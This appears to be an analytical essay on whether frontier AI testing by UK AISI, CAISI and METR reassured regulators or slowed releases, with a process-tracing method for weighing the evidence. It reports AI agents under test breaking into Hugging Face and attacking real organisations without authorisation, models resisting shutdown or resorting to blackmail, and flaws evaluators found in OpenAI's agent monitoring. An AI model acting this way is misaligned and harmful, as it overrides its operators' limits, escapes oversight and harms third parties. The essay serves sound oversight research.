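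Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to push Congress towards lighter rules that Trump would sign. If a stricter bill reaches him, he can cite the accord as proof that companies already test their models and hire outside auditors. A veto on those grounds would be far better evidence that testing forestalled a law than Newsom's veto was.

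## What outsiders learned from the tests, and on what terms

According to the friction account, capability testing also gives people outside the companies evidence they can act on. For example, British ministers cited UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview only eight days after Anthropic announced the model.

### From a hacking test to a letter from ministers

The UK AI Security Institute had been testing models' hacking ability since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with several generations of earlier models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

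UK AISI also used two simulated networks to test whether Mythos Preview could carry out a long attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not finish the other network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. But it got stuck on the site's ordinary computer systems, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

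Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The networks had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside, but the agency could not say for sure how the model would do against well-defended ones.

On April 15 Britain's technology secretary and security minister wrote an open letter to businesses, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They reported that UK AISI had found Mythos substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model the institute had assessed before. They asked company boards to discuss the risk, get a government-backed security certificate and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency.

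A month later the FCA, which regulates financial firms, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They asked firms to find and fix software flaws faster, and to make sure their senior managers understood what frontier models could do. *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026), published by the Bank of England, also lists NCSC guidance on preparing for a wave of urgent software fixes. The statement created no new duties, but the law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing, *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), called it a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply the existing ones.

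The findings therefore reached people who could use them, but how much UK AISI's tests added is less clear. Anthropic had already announced that the model was dangerous, so ministers might have written to businesses without the tests. The ministers said the steps they recommended were the same as for ordinary cyberattacks, and the financial regulators' statement does not mention UK AISI. No figures have turned up on how many firms followed the advice.

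The tests helped outsiders most clearly as an independent check on Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to exaggerate. The programmer Willison (2026) took the results as support for the company's claims. He also relayed Drew Breunig's observation that the model kept doing better as UK AISI let it process more text, which costs more money. Breunig inferred that defenders would have to spend more on finding flaws in their own systems than attackers spend on exploiting them.

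Others, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, thought early claims might overstate the immediate threat, The Record reported. Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on a range of hacking tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. In response, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compiled all the public evidence its researchers could find. Published tests made this argument possible, because outsiders would otherwise have had only each company's description of its own model.

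### What happens to a finding on the way

Kendall and Jarvis also wrote in the letter that, according to UK AISI, the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The doubling UK AISI had measured was only in the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert.

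The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, puts the doubling time at 8 months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The ministers may have rounded the figure down or included the newest results. Tasks get about six times longer in a year if the doubling time is 4.7 months, and eight times longer if it is four months.

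UK AISI attached many qualifications to its estimate. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and it has few human timings for them. It also limited how much text a model could process, which understates what the newest models can do. The letter includes none of these qualifications. The simplification made the news more alarming in this case, but if ministers routinely drop the qualifications from reassuring results too, they could become complacent, as critics fear.

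The letter did contain some reassurance. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that, thanks to UK AISI, the government had an "independently verified, robust assessment" of current capabilities. They asked businesses to protect themselves but asked nothing of Anthropic, and critics can fairly object to that, since Anthropic had developed the dangerous model. The advice was still useful because attackers might soon get a similar model from another company, whatever Britain required of Anthropic.

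Government testers also report problems to developers privately. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Such fixes change a product without first giving the public any evidence, so they support the friction account's claim about releases more than its claim about shared evidence.

UK AISI combines results from many models in its Frontier AI Trends Report. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review written for governments by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also draws on published tests. Policymakers can learn more from a trend across companies than from one system card. But repeating the same test result in several official documents adds no new evidence for it.

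### Results that stay secret

Reviews of this kind depend on testers publishing their work, and testers in the United States were publishing less. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, many of them unpublished. That month, the White House made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop issuing public reports while agencies carried out the president's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

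CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, so officials could still act on its results, but legislators, researchers and voters could not see them. Governments have good reasons to keep some findings secret, since a detailed account of an attack could help criminals and some tests use classified information. But UK AISI published success rates and described its simulated networks in general terms, so a government can tell the public a good deal without instructing attackers.

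OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers and proposed giving it more resources. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the unit's technical skill and its relationships with companies. The alternative to CAISI was a larger role for the security agencies, and analysts quoted in the same report thought developers might worry that those agencies would slow their releases. OpenAI's preference is therefore some evidence that it expected less delay from CAISI, though a company would also prefer testers who understand its product.

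UK AISI could inform ministers quickly in April because it had tested Mythos Preview before deployment. In September the US government asked developers to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI did, and news broke that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from UK AISI. By the autumn UK AISI was losing access to new models, though it still published its findings. The American institute had kept its access but stopped publishing.

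Developers can also leave outsiders without any results. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* noted in May 2025 that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It argued that a company could release a model capable of helping to make a biological weapon without politicians knowing. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model, though a summary may still leave out details that a biosecurity official needs.

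### Can evaluators criticise the companies they depend on?

Third-party evaluators rely on developers for access to models and often for permission to publish. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in an interview that she would not describe METR's work up to then as "providing meaningful oversight". METR did some of that work under confidentiality agreements and had no formal authorisation to warn anyone if it found something worrying. The ControlAI adviser also reports that insiders privately said they would lose access if they spoke publicly against AI companies, but these sources are anonymous.

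METR has since criticised Anthropic in public without ending their relationship. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, a document assessing the dangers of the company's own models, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. Three months later Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to its internal data.

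However, METR was criticising Anthropic's reasoning, and publicly recommending the withdrawal of a profitable model would be a harder test of METR's independence. An evaluator might also publish some criticisms and not others, and outsiders can't see the ones it holds back.

The ControlAI adviser also cites the movement of staff from AI companies to evaluators. METR's chief executive previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and UK AISI's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The adviser worries that such evaluators will overlook the same dangers as the companies, or will soften a finding to stay on good terms with friends and possible future employers. Defenders reply that critics should judge evaluators by specific decisions. The adviser answers that confidentiality hides many of those decisions, so personal and professional ties may be the best evidence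 outsiders have.

The adviser's answer was stronger when METR could say little about its work than it is now that METR publishes critical reviews. Ties to a company can also count against a tester. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took over CAISI. The Hindustan Times reported that some officials thought the request stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic.

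### More access, but less for the public to check

Evaluators' access has grown a great deal. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report, so METR could check whether the redactions mattered, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes.

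Evaluators then began working inside the companies. In July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. After Amodei's September essay, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic's arrangement has three levels of access and places six METR employees at the highest.

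The terms differ considerably:

| Work | What evaluators could examine | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Study of four developers, February–March 2026 | Internal models, including their unedited reasoning | Findings, with no important redactions except where noted |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, without saying what OpenAI had removed |
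| METR's study of Anthropic's pace, August–October 2026 | Scores of unreleased models, training data and about 15 staff interviews | Findings, after Anthropic removed any non-public information it chose |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Findings Anthropic cannot veto, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
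| SecureBio's review of an Anthropic risk report, 2026 | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |

In the OpenAI pilot, the evaluators found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a summary, so OpenAI learned far more from this work than outsiders did.

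Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Unlike banks, however, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic also wants evaluators of frontier models to be able to publish without prior restrictions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), though SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

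Security professionals disagreed about whether six people were enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that the six would spend most of their time trying to keep up with internal documents and would miss things. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, because six people inside the company will learn more than outsiders could but could still miss things. Legislators may nevertheless assume that they have examined everything.

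According to CNA's October report, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant power over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, but Anthropic became more open during the talks. METR proposed its own terms the day before Anthropic's announcement, including private interviews with staff and timely publication. In December the commentator thezvi complained that, to protect their intellectual property, the companies were still not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, though he called the original commitment excellent.

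### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is the most important result so far from this deeper access, but it did not come from the embedded team. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the project was separate from the embedding programme and began well before it. So there is still little public evidence of what the embedded evaluators have changed.

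METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They estimated that progress since October 2025, measured on an index that combines scores from many tests, had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. They attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. They saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though they had changed their minds about possible obstacles several times.

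Anthropic had itself reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for a recent model, Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models. Since 1.7 lies within METR's range of uncertainty, outsiders learned little from the higher estimate alone. They learned more from METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

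METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. People who read only Anthropic's report would have been less worried than the evidence justified, and testers with access to the company's data publicly corrected this.

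The public cannot check the correction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. By contrast, Sato, a METR staff member, says METR's redactions from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 did not affect its conclusions. McCandlish defended the cuts at Anthropic, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That fear is reasonable, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement, which METR and Anthropic's researchers say they hold with considerable uncertainty.

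A government could examine the evidence without publishing it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, suggests that Congress subpoena the full version, which is about 100 pages long. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Legislators would need legal powers to read the document even though it came from voluntary testing.

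WPXI noted that Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run weeks after METR published its finding. METR's report may have added to the pressure on him, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

### Did testing take money and people from campaigning?

The ControlAI adviser argues that the money and talent spent on evaluations would have done more good in campaigns for binding rules. This could be true even if every test were accurate and every evaluator fully independent.

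Governments fund UK AISI and CAISI, and they would hardly have given that money to groups lobbying them to ban superintelligent AI. The argument that testing drew money away from campaigning therefore applies mainly to donations to nonprofits such as METR. Donors worried about extinction might well have funded campaigners instead, though some chose evaluation because it seemed less confrontational and might not have funded lobbying.

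The argument that testing drew talent away from campaigning is stronger, because staff at government institutes could have worked for campaign groups. But many of them are engineers and scientists who might otherwise have done technical research or joined an AI company. A good tester would also help a campaign only if they were persuasive or had expertise that legislators value.

The adviser also searched evaluators' websites for the word "extinction" and found no results for UK AISI, two for METR and one for Apollo Research. This suggests that they avoid the word, but the search misses their many discussions of "catastrophic" risk, including the one in METR's mission statement. The choice of word may still matter politically, because a legislator could take a warning about catastrophic hacking to mean expensive damage and not realise that some evaluators worry about human extinction.

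Campaigners themselves use test results. According to the adviser, ControlAI has sometimes cited evaluators' studies and now more often uses findings that models resisted being shut down or resorted to blackmail. Those findings concern behaviour more than dangerous capabilities, and the adviser considers the 2023 warning from leading experts far more useful. Still, some testing clearly helps the campaigns that testing is said to weaken. Estimating the overall effect would require finding out where the donors and staff would otherwise have gone, perhaps by surveying them, but no such survey has been found.

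### Tests and accidents as evidence

Hugging Face disclosed in mid-July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI discovered four days later that the models it had been testing were probably responsible. On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report on the breach, and METR published a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

UK AISI had an accident of its own. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 during a routine hacking test. Some of the agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. UK AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do.

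The July accidents showed governments that agents could attack real targets that nobody had told them to attack. UK AISI's April results had not shown this, because the institute had explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack the simulated networks. A capability test can show that a model is able to break into a network, but officials also need to know whether it will do so without instructions.

Governments reacted to both test results and accidents. The European Commission responded more strongly to the break-ins by OpenAI's agents than to OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. In Britain and the United States, the test findings about Mythos Preview prompted the ministers' letter and talk of mandatory review in the spring, before either accident. The tests therefore gave those two governments about three months' warning.

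An accident can also become public without the developer's permission, as this one did when Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But Hugging Face could not explain by itself why the agents acted as they did. Explaining that required people with access to OpenAI's records and experience studying AI agents. METR had gained that experience through years of voluntary testing, which supports its argument that independent institutions should exist before an emergency.

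Treating the Hugging Face breach as a substitute for testing would still be misleading, because a test caused it, though agents doing ordinary work might have caused a similar breach later. The investigation produced useful evidence, but the harm to Hugging Face is a downside of testing. Governments can also learn from a computer break-in with tolerable harm, but a comparable accident with a biological weapon could kill a great many people before anyone learned from it.

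## Which observations could tell the accounts apart

Critics and defenders can both find support in the record of 2023 to 2026, partly because much of it would look the same whichever side were right. Neither side should be surprised when a model passes its tests and goes on sale. An event helps tell the accounts apart if it would be much more surprising under one than under another.

### Evidence a claim must survive, and evidence that nearly proves it

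Political scientists have a method for telling such accounts apart, called process tracing. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, describes it as the systematic study of evidence from within a single case to assess rival explanations of that case. It suits this dispute because SB 1047 and GPT-6 Astra are single cases that nobody can rerun without the tests. The investigator asks who knew what, when they knew it and what they did next.

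The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the standard tests in 1997. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, explains how each one strengthens or weakens a claim and its rivals.

Failing a hoop test rules a claim out, but passing one supports it only slightly. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town on the day of the murder, but so were thousands of other people. If a test result delayed a release, the people who decided on the delay must have had a result before they decided. The claim that a test result led Anthropic to postpone its next training run fails this hoop test, because no particular finding prompted the postponement. The claim that testing contributed to the veto of SB 1047 passes a similar one, since Governor Newsom's veto message shows that he knew about the US AI Safety Institute. But he would probably have known about it whatever his reasons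 for the veto were.

Passing a smoking-gun test nearly proves a claim, but failing it barely weakens the claim, because such strong evidence is usually missing even when the claim is true. A company memo postponing a launch because of a test score would nearly prove that testing slowed that release.

Most public evidence on capability testing is weaker than either. Collier calls such evidence "straws in the wind". Several pieces that support the same account can together make a good case for it.

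The strength of a piece of evidence depends on the claim it is used to test. In 2025, OpenAI offered testing in return for relief from state law. The offer nearly proves that a leading company wanted to use testing that way, but it is only weak evidence on whether testing prevented any law, because legislators did not accept it.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop the named tests and measure every clue by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the clue is if one account is true than if the other is. Another scholar had illustrated a smoking gun with evidence four times as probable under one explanation as under its rival. Fairfield and Charman call that noticeable but not decisive, and suggest that decisive evidence should be about 1,000 times as probable.

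### What each account predicts

Fairfield and Charman also insist on comparing a claim with specific rival explanations, because simply denying the claim leaves open almost any alternative. Their worked example is Chile's 2005 reform, which ended a tax break for the rich after the right-wing opposition stopped resisting. Fairfield argues that the opposition gave in because the president had publicly challenged it, during an election campaign, to prove that it cared about inequality.

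Government insiders told her that the right had blocked the same measure several times before. She and Charman judge this about 1,000 times as probable if the right gave way because of the president's challenge as it would be if the cause was Chile's consensus-minded party system, because the party system had been the same on the earlier occasions. This is strong evidence against the party-system explanation. It is only weak evidence against the explanation that the right's wealthy supporters had fewer assets left to protect, since it is only about twice as probable under the president's challenge as under that explanation.

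A costly delay to a model is likewise strong evidence against the no-effect account. It is weaker evidence against the reassurance account, because a company that tests mainly for show might still accept an occasional delay to make its testing look credible.

| Observation | If testing mainly reassured | If testing mainly caused friction | If testing had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes and ships on schedule | Likely | Likely | Likely |
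| A company delays a release at real cost, and its records trace the delay to a test result | Unlikely | Likely | Very unlikely |
| A company expects a bad result, builds safeguards in advance and ships on time | Possible | Likely | Unlikely |
| A legislator drops a strict bill and cites testing | Likely | Unlikely | Possible, as an excuse |
| A legislator cites an alarming result in a bill that could stop releases | Unlikely | Likely | Possible, as a talking point |
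| A company offers testing in return for relief from state law | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| A company loosens a threshold that its next model would cross | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Releases and laws take the same course where nobody tests | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

The three accounts are mutually exclusive only because each concerns testing's main effect. Testing may well have eased some releases and delayed others. *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* (2017) calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare" in social science. Fairfield and Charman handle this by dividing a mixture of explanations into steps, which here would run from almost all reassurance, through roughly equal parts, to almost all friction. They admit that the boundaries between steps are hard to draw.

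A loosened threshold counts mostly against the no-effect account, although it at first seems to support the critics. A company has little reason to rewrite a rule that doesn't constrain it, so the change suggests that the old threshold would have done so.

An alarming test report is weaker evidence of friction than it seems because, as Leicht argues, such reports also work as advertising. A company might publish the same report under any of the three accounts.

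Statements by the people involved need similar care. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the fact that a particular person said something as the evidence, and asking how likely that person was to say it under each explanation. A legislator who gave in to lobbying might use the existence of tests as an excuse for dropping a bill. A company that held a model back because it was short of computing power might prefer to say that a test result was the reason. What people wrote privately before a decision is usually better evidence than their public explanations afterwards.

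### Friction without a delay

Counting only release delays underestimates the friction from testing, because companies can build safeguards in advance. Suppose tests during training suggest that a model will cross a biology threshold in three months. The company assigns 20 engineers to build misuse filters, and they finish in time for the planned launch. Testing has led to five engineer-years of work and a safer product without delaying the release. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent may be examples of this.

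But a defender could explain away every missing delay this way, and a critic could dismiss every costly delay as publicity. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, written for people who evaluate British higher education programmes, sensibly advises that the more someone modifies an explanation to fit awkward evidence, the more important it is to find and test new implications of the modified version.

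If companies built safeguards because of tests, their records should show that the work began soon after an early result, or a forecast of one, and focused on the dangers where the results were most worrying. If they only wanted to protect their reputations, the work would have begun without any test result and focused mostly on whatever might embarrass them in the press.

TASO also discusses when a lack of evidence means that there was nothing to find. Someone who feels in a pocket for change and finds none can be fairly sure the pocket is empty. No outside evaluator is known to have forced a company to hold back a model. A company would have struggled to hide this, so the lack of known cases suggests that it hasn't happened. Evaluators who privately persuaded a company to wait may have signed confidentiality agreements, so the lack of reports of private persuasion is much weaker evidence.

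The critics have the same problem. Legislators usually explain in public why they voted against a bill, but hardly ever why they decided not to write one. If testing prevented regulation mainly by keeping bills off the agenda, it would have left very little evidence.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose someone starts out thinking the reassurance and friction accounts are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. They then learn that one company held back a model at real cost and that another offered testing in return for relief from state law. The probabilities in this example are invented.

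They give the hold a probability of 0.3 if testing mainly reassured regulators and 0.7 if it mainly caused friction. They give the offer 0.7 if testing mainly reassured regulators and still 0.4 if it mainly caused friction, because a company that finds testing expensive may want something in return.

The hold multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the offer multiplies them by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Together they give odds of 0.75 to 1, or a 43% probability for the reassurance account and 57% for the friction account.

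Fairfield and Charman express such results in decibels, as is done for sound, so a tenfold change in the odds is 10 decibels. Together, the two events move the odds about 1.2 decibels towards the friction account, while the smallest change in loudness that people notice is roughly 3 decibels. The events largely cancel out, so this person has learned almost nothing about which account is right.

The calculation also leaves out the no-effect account. If under that account the hold has a probability of 0.1 and the offer 0.5, and all three accounts start out equally likely, their probabilities become 39% for reassurance, 52% for friction and 9% for no effect. The odds of reassurance against friction are still 0.75 to 1.

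Small changes to the inputs are enough to change which account comes out ahead:

| Change to the inputs | Odds of reassurance to friction | Probability of reassurance |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.75 | 43% |
| Hold has probability 0.5 under reassurance | 1.25 | 56% |
| Hold has probability 0.1 under reassurance | 0.25 | 20% |
| Offer has probability 0.2 under friction | 1.50 | 60% |
| Offer has probability 0.7 under friction | 0.43 | 30% |
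| Starting odds of 2 to 1 for reassurance | 1.50 | 60% |
| Starting odds of 2 to 1 for friction | 0.38 | 27% |

The 0.3 is probably the most contested input, and a critic and a defender who agree on every fact about the hold can still disagree about it. The critic can argue for 0.5, because only the company can confirm some holds and a reputation for caution may be good for business. The defender can argue for 0.1, because delays are expensive and a company that tested only for show would be unlikely to accept one.

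Fairfield and Charman think finding such disagreements is one of the best uses of the method, but they are much less confident in the final percentage. There is no clear procedure for turning a story about politics into a probability, and when evidence points both ways, the percentage may depend on arbitrary choices.

### Why related observations count for less

OpenAI made two such offers in 2025, but both came from the same executive, and anybody who had read the first would have half expected the second. If, given the first offer, the second had a probability of 0.8 under reassurance and 0.7 under friction, it would raise the odds only to 0.86 to 1, or 46% for reassurance. Multiplying by 1.75 again would treat the second offer as independent evidence and raise the odds to 1.31 to 1, or 57%, putting the critics ahead.

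Defenders can make the same mistake with holds by treating a second hold as independent of the first, which would cut the probability of the reassurance account from 43% to 24%. If both holds came from the same company and concerned the same kind of danger, the second might have a probability, given the first, of 0.8 under the reassurance account and 0.9 under the friction account. The probability of the reassurance account would then fall only to 40%.

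Two observations can be related even if neither caused the other. The 2026 holds at Anthropic and OpenAI both followed a jump in models' hacking ability, so they are less independent than holds at two companies in different years would be. A dozen news reports about Amodei's November essay count as one observation because they show only that he made certain claims. In the Chilean case, Fairfield and Charman treated interviews with a former president and a finance ministry official as one piece of evidence, because the two had presumably discussed the reform and come to share a view of it.

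Selective disclosure makes the problem worse, because a company has good reason to announce that it held back a model and strong reason to keep quiet if it found a problem and launched anyway. The public record will therefore overstate how often companies that find a problem hold the model back, even if every reported hold is real.

### Comparing developers

Comparisons between groups could in principle measure the effect of testing more directly, but other differences between the groups, called confounders, could produce the same pattern.

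OpenAI and Anthropic test heavily and publish long reports, while DeepSeek had reported no safety tests when Bowen and colleagues looked in 2025. If testing slows releases, OpenAI and Anthropic should take longer between finishing a model and releasing it. But the delays could also differ because OpenAI and Anthropic may have more dangerous models and more cautious customers, and because DeepSeek works under Chinese law. A developer that publishes no test results may also have run tests.

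Even a perfect comparison between companies that test and companies that don't would show only whether testing changed how easily a company could release its own models. If testing by the leading companies reassures legislators enough that they hold off on new rules, a company that tests nothing avoids those rules too, so the comparison would not detect that effect.

### Comparing risks

Tests for hacking and some biological dangers are fairly good, but tests for a model acting against its developer's wishes are much weaker. The friction account predicts that companies and officials will act sooner on the dangers they can test, while the reassurance account predicts that those dangers will attract weaker rules than equally serious dangers without tests.

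The main confounder is that people build tests for dangers that already worry them. If hacking draws more action than loss of control, the reason might be that earlier worry and not the tests. Some harms also already have identifiable victims, and legislators may respond to those harms without waiting for test results.

A new test result for an old model would be more informative. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, did far better at exploiting software flaws once a second team gave it better tools. If a company tightened its safeguards on an existing model soon after such a result, growing capability could not be the reason. News of an attack or a rival's decision could still explain the change, but those are easier to check.

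### Comparing countries

Britain set up a large testing institute that relies on companies to give it access voluntarily, while the European Union passed a binding law. At first sight, Britain used an institute in place of regulation, as critics would expect.

However, European legislators had begun work on the AI Act before either the British or the American institute existed. A government that is already reluctant to regulate may also set up an institute because it is cheaper than regulation and annoys fewer companies. In that case, the institute did not cause the reluctance. The United States has a further reason to hesitate, since most leading developers are American.

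Officials in Brussels can also read what UK AISI publishes, so a country without its own institute can still have access to test results. With only a handful of governments to compare, one unusual election could change the pattern.

Comparing American states doesn't enlarge the sample, because CAISI's tests are equally available to all of them. Differences between California and Texas therefore can't come from whether the federal government was testing, but they might come from how much legislators in each state knew about the tests. Researchers could find that out by asking the legislators.

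### Before and after May 2026

After three new agreements in May 2026, CAISI could test models from every major American frontier developer. In six known cases, a company changed a release because of a worrying test result. Three of these came in the 40 months before May 2026 and three in the seven months from May to November, nearly six times the earlier rate.

The agreements probably explain little of that increase. OpenAI and Anthropic made all six decisions, and their agreements with the institute dated from 2024. Models had also become much better at hacking, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the government had shown with Fable 5 that it might suspend a model. Mythos Preview had alarmed Washington weeks before the three new agreements, so that alarm may have led to them as well as to the increase.

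Comparing Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which were new to CAISI's tests, with OpenAI and Anthropic over the same months would remove some of this. If the tests slow releases, the time between the end of training and launch should have grown more at the three newcomers. Most of the dates when training ended are not public. OpenAI and Anthropic also had accidents and political fights that summer, which would make the newcomers look quick by comparison and could hide a real effect of the tests.

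In June, CAISI stopped publishing its assessments but kept testing, which allows another comparison. If the published results had mainly reassured legislators, their support for rules should have grown once publication stopped. If the results had mainly alarmed them, it should have fallen. House proposals did become stricter by November, but the break-ins and an election in which AI was a major issue happened in between, and either could explain the change.

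### The records that would help most

Internal release memos would be the best evidence of whether tests changed releases. A useful memo would give the launch date planned before the result, the people who saw the result, the options they considered and what they changed. One memo could establish why one release was delayed, but judging the main effect of testing would require memos from a sample of releases chosen before anyone had read the memos. If none of 20 randomly chosen memos recorded a change caused by a test, the share of all memos recording one would probably be below 14%.

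Staff may write memos with lawyers or journalists in mind, and some decisions leave no memo. Bookings of computing power, contracts with launch partners and the dates on engineering tasks would help check the memos. They would also show whether a company had built safeguards in anticipation of the test results.

Dated test plans would show which result the company had said would stop a release, how many runs it intended and which version of the model it planned to test. A plan in which no score could have affected the launch would be evidence against friction for that release, unless an earlier test had already changed the model or its safeguards. The plan would also show whether the company moved the threshold after seeing the score. Companies worried about secrecy could give an evaluator a sealed copy before testing began. Leicht wants release recommendations, which could come from a neutral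 body that combines several results. These would provide dated advice to compare with what the company then did.

The most valuable records on legislation are successive drafts of bills, along with the comments companies sent and the notes legislators' staff wrote to each other. New York's RAISE Act is a good case to study because it lost its ban on dangerous releases during negotiations with the governor. If the notes show that officials thought the ban was unnecessary because companies already tested their models, that would be the best evidence so far for the reassurance account. If the notes cover only jobs, competition and the risk of lawsuits, testing probably made little difference there. Researchers would have to interview legislators and their staff to learn about bills that nobody drafted.

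Companies and governments will not hand over most of this voluntarily. Official inquiries can compel them to, and the European Commission has already begun asking about evaluations. Congress could ask CAISI for its unpublished assessments, including what each company fixed before release and which officials learned of the findings. But inquiries tend to follow accidents, and documents about the Hugging Face break-in would reveal little about a model that passed its tests and launched without incident. To measure the effect of testing, investigators would also have to request files on releases where nothing went wrong.
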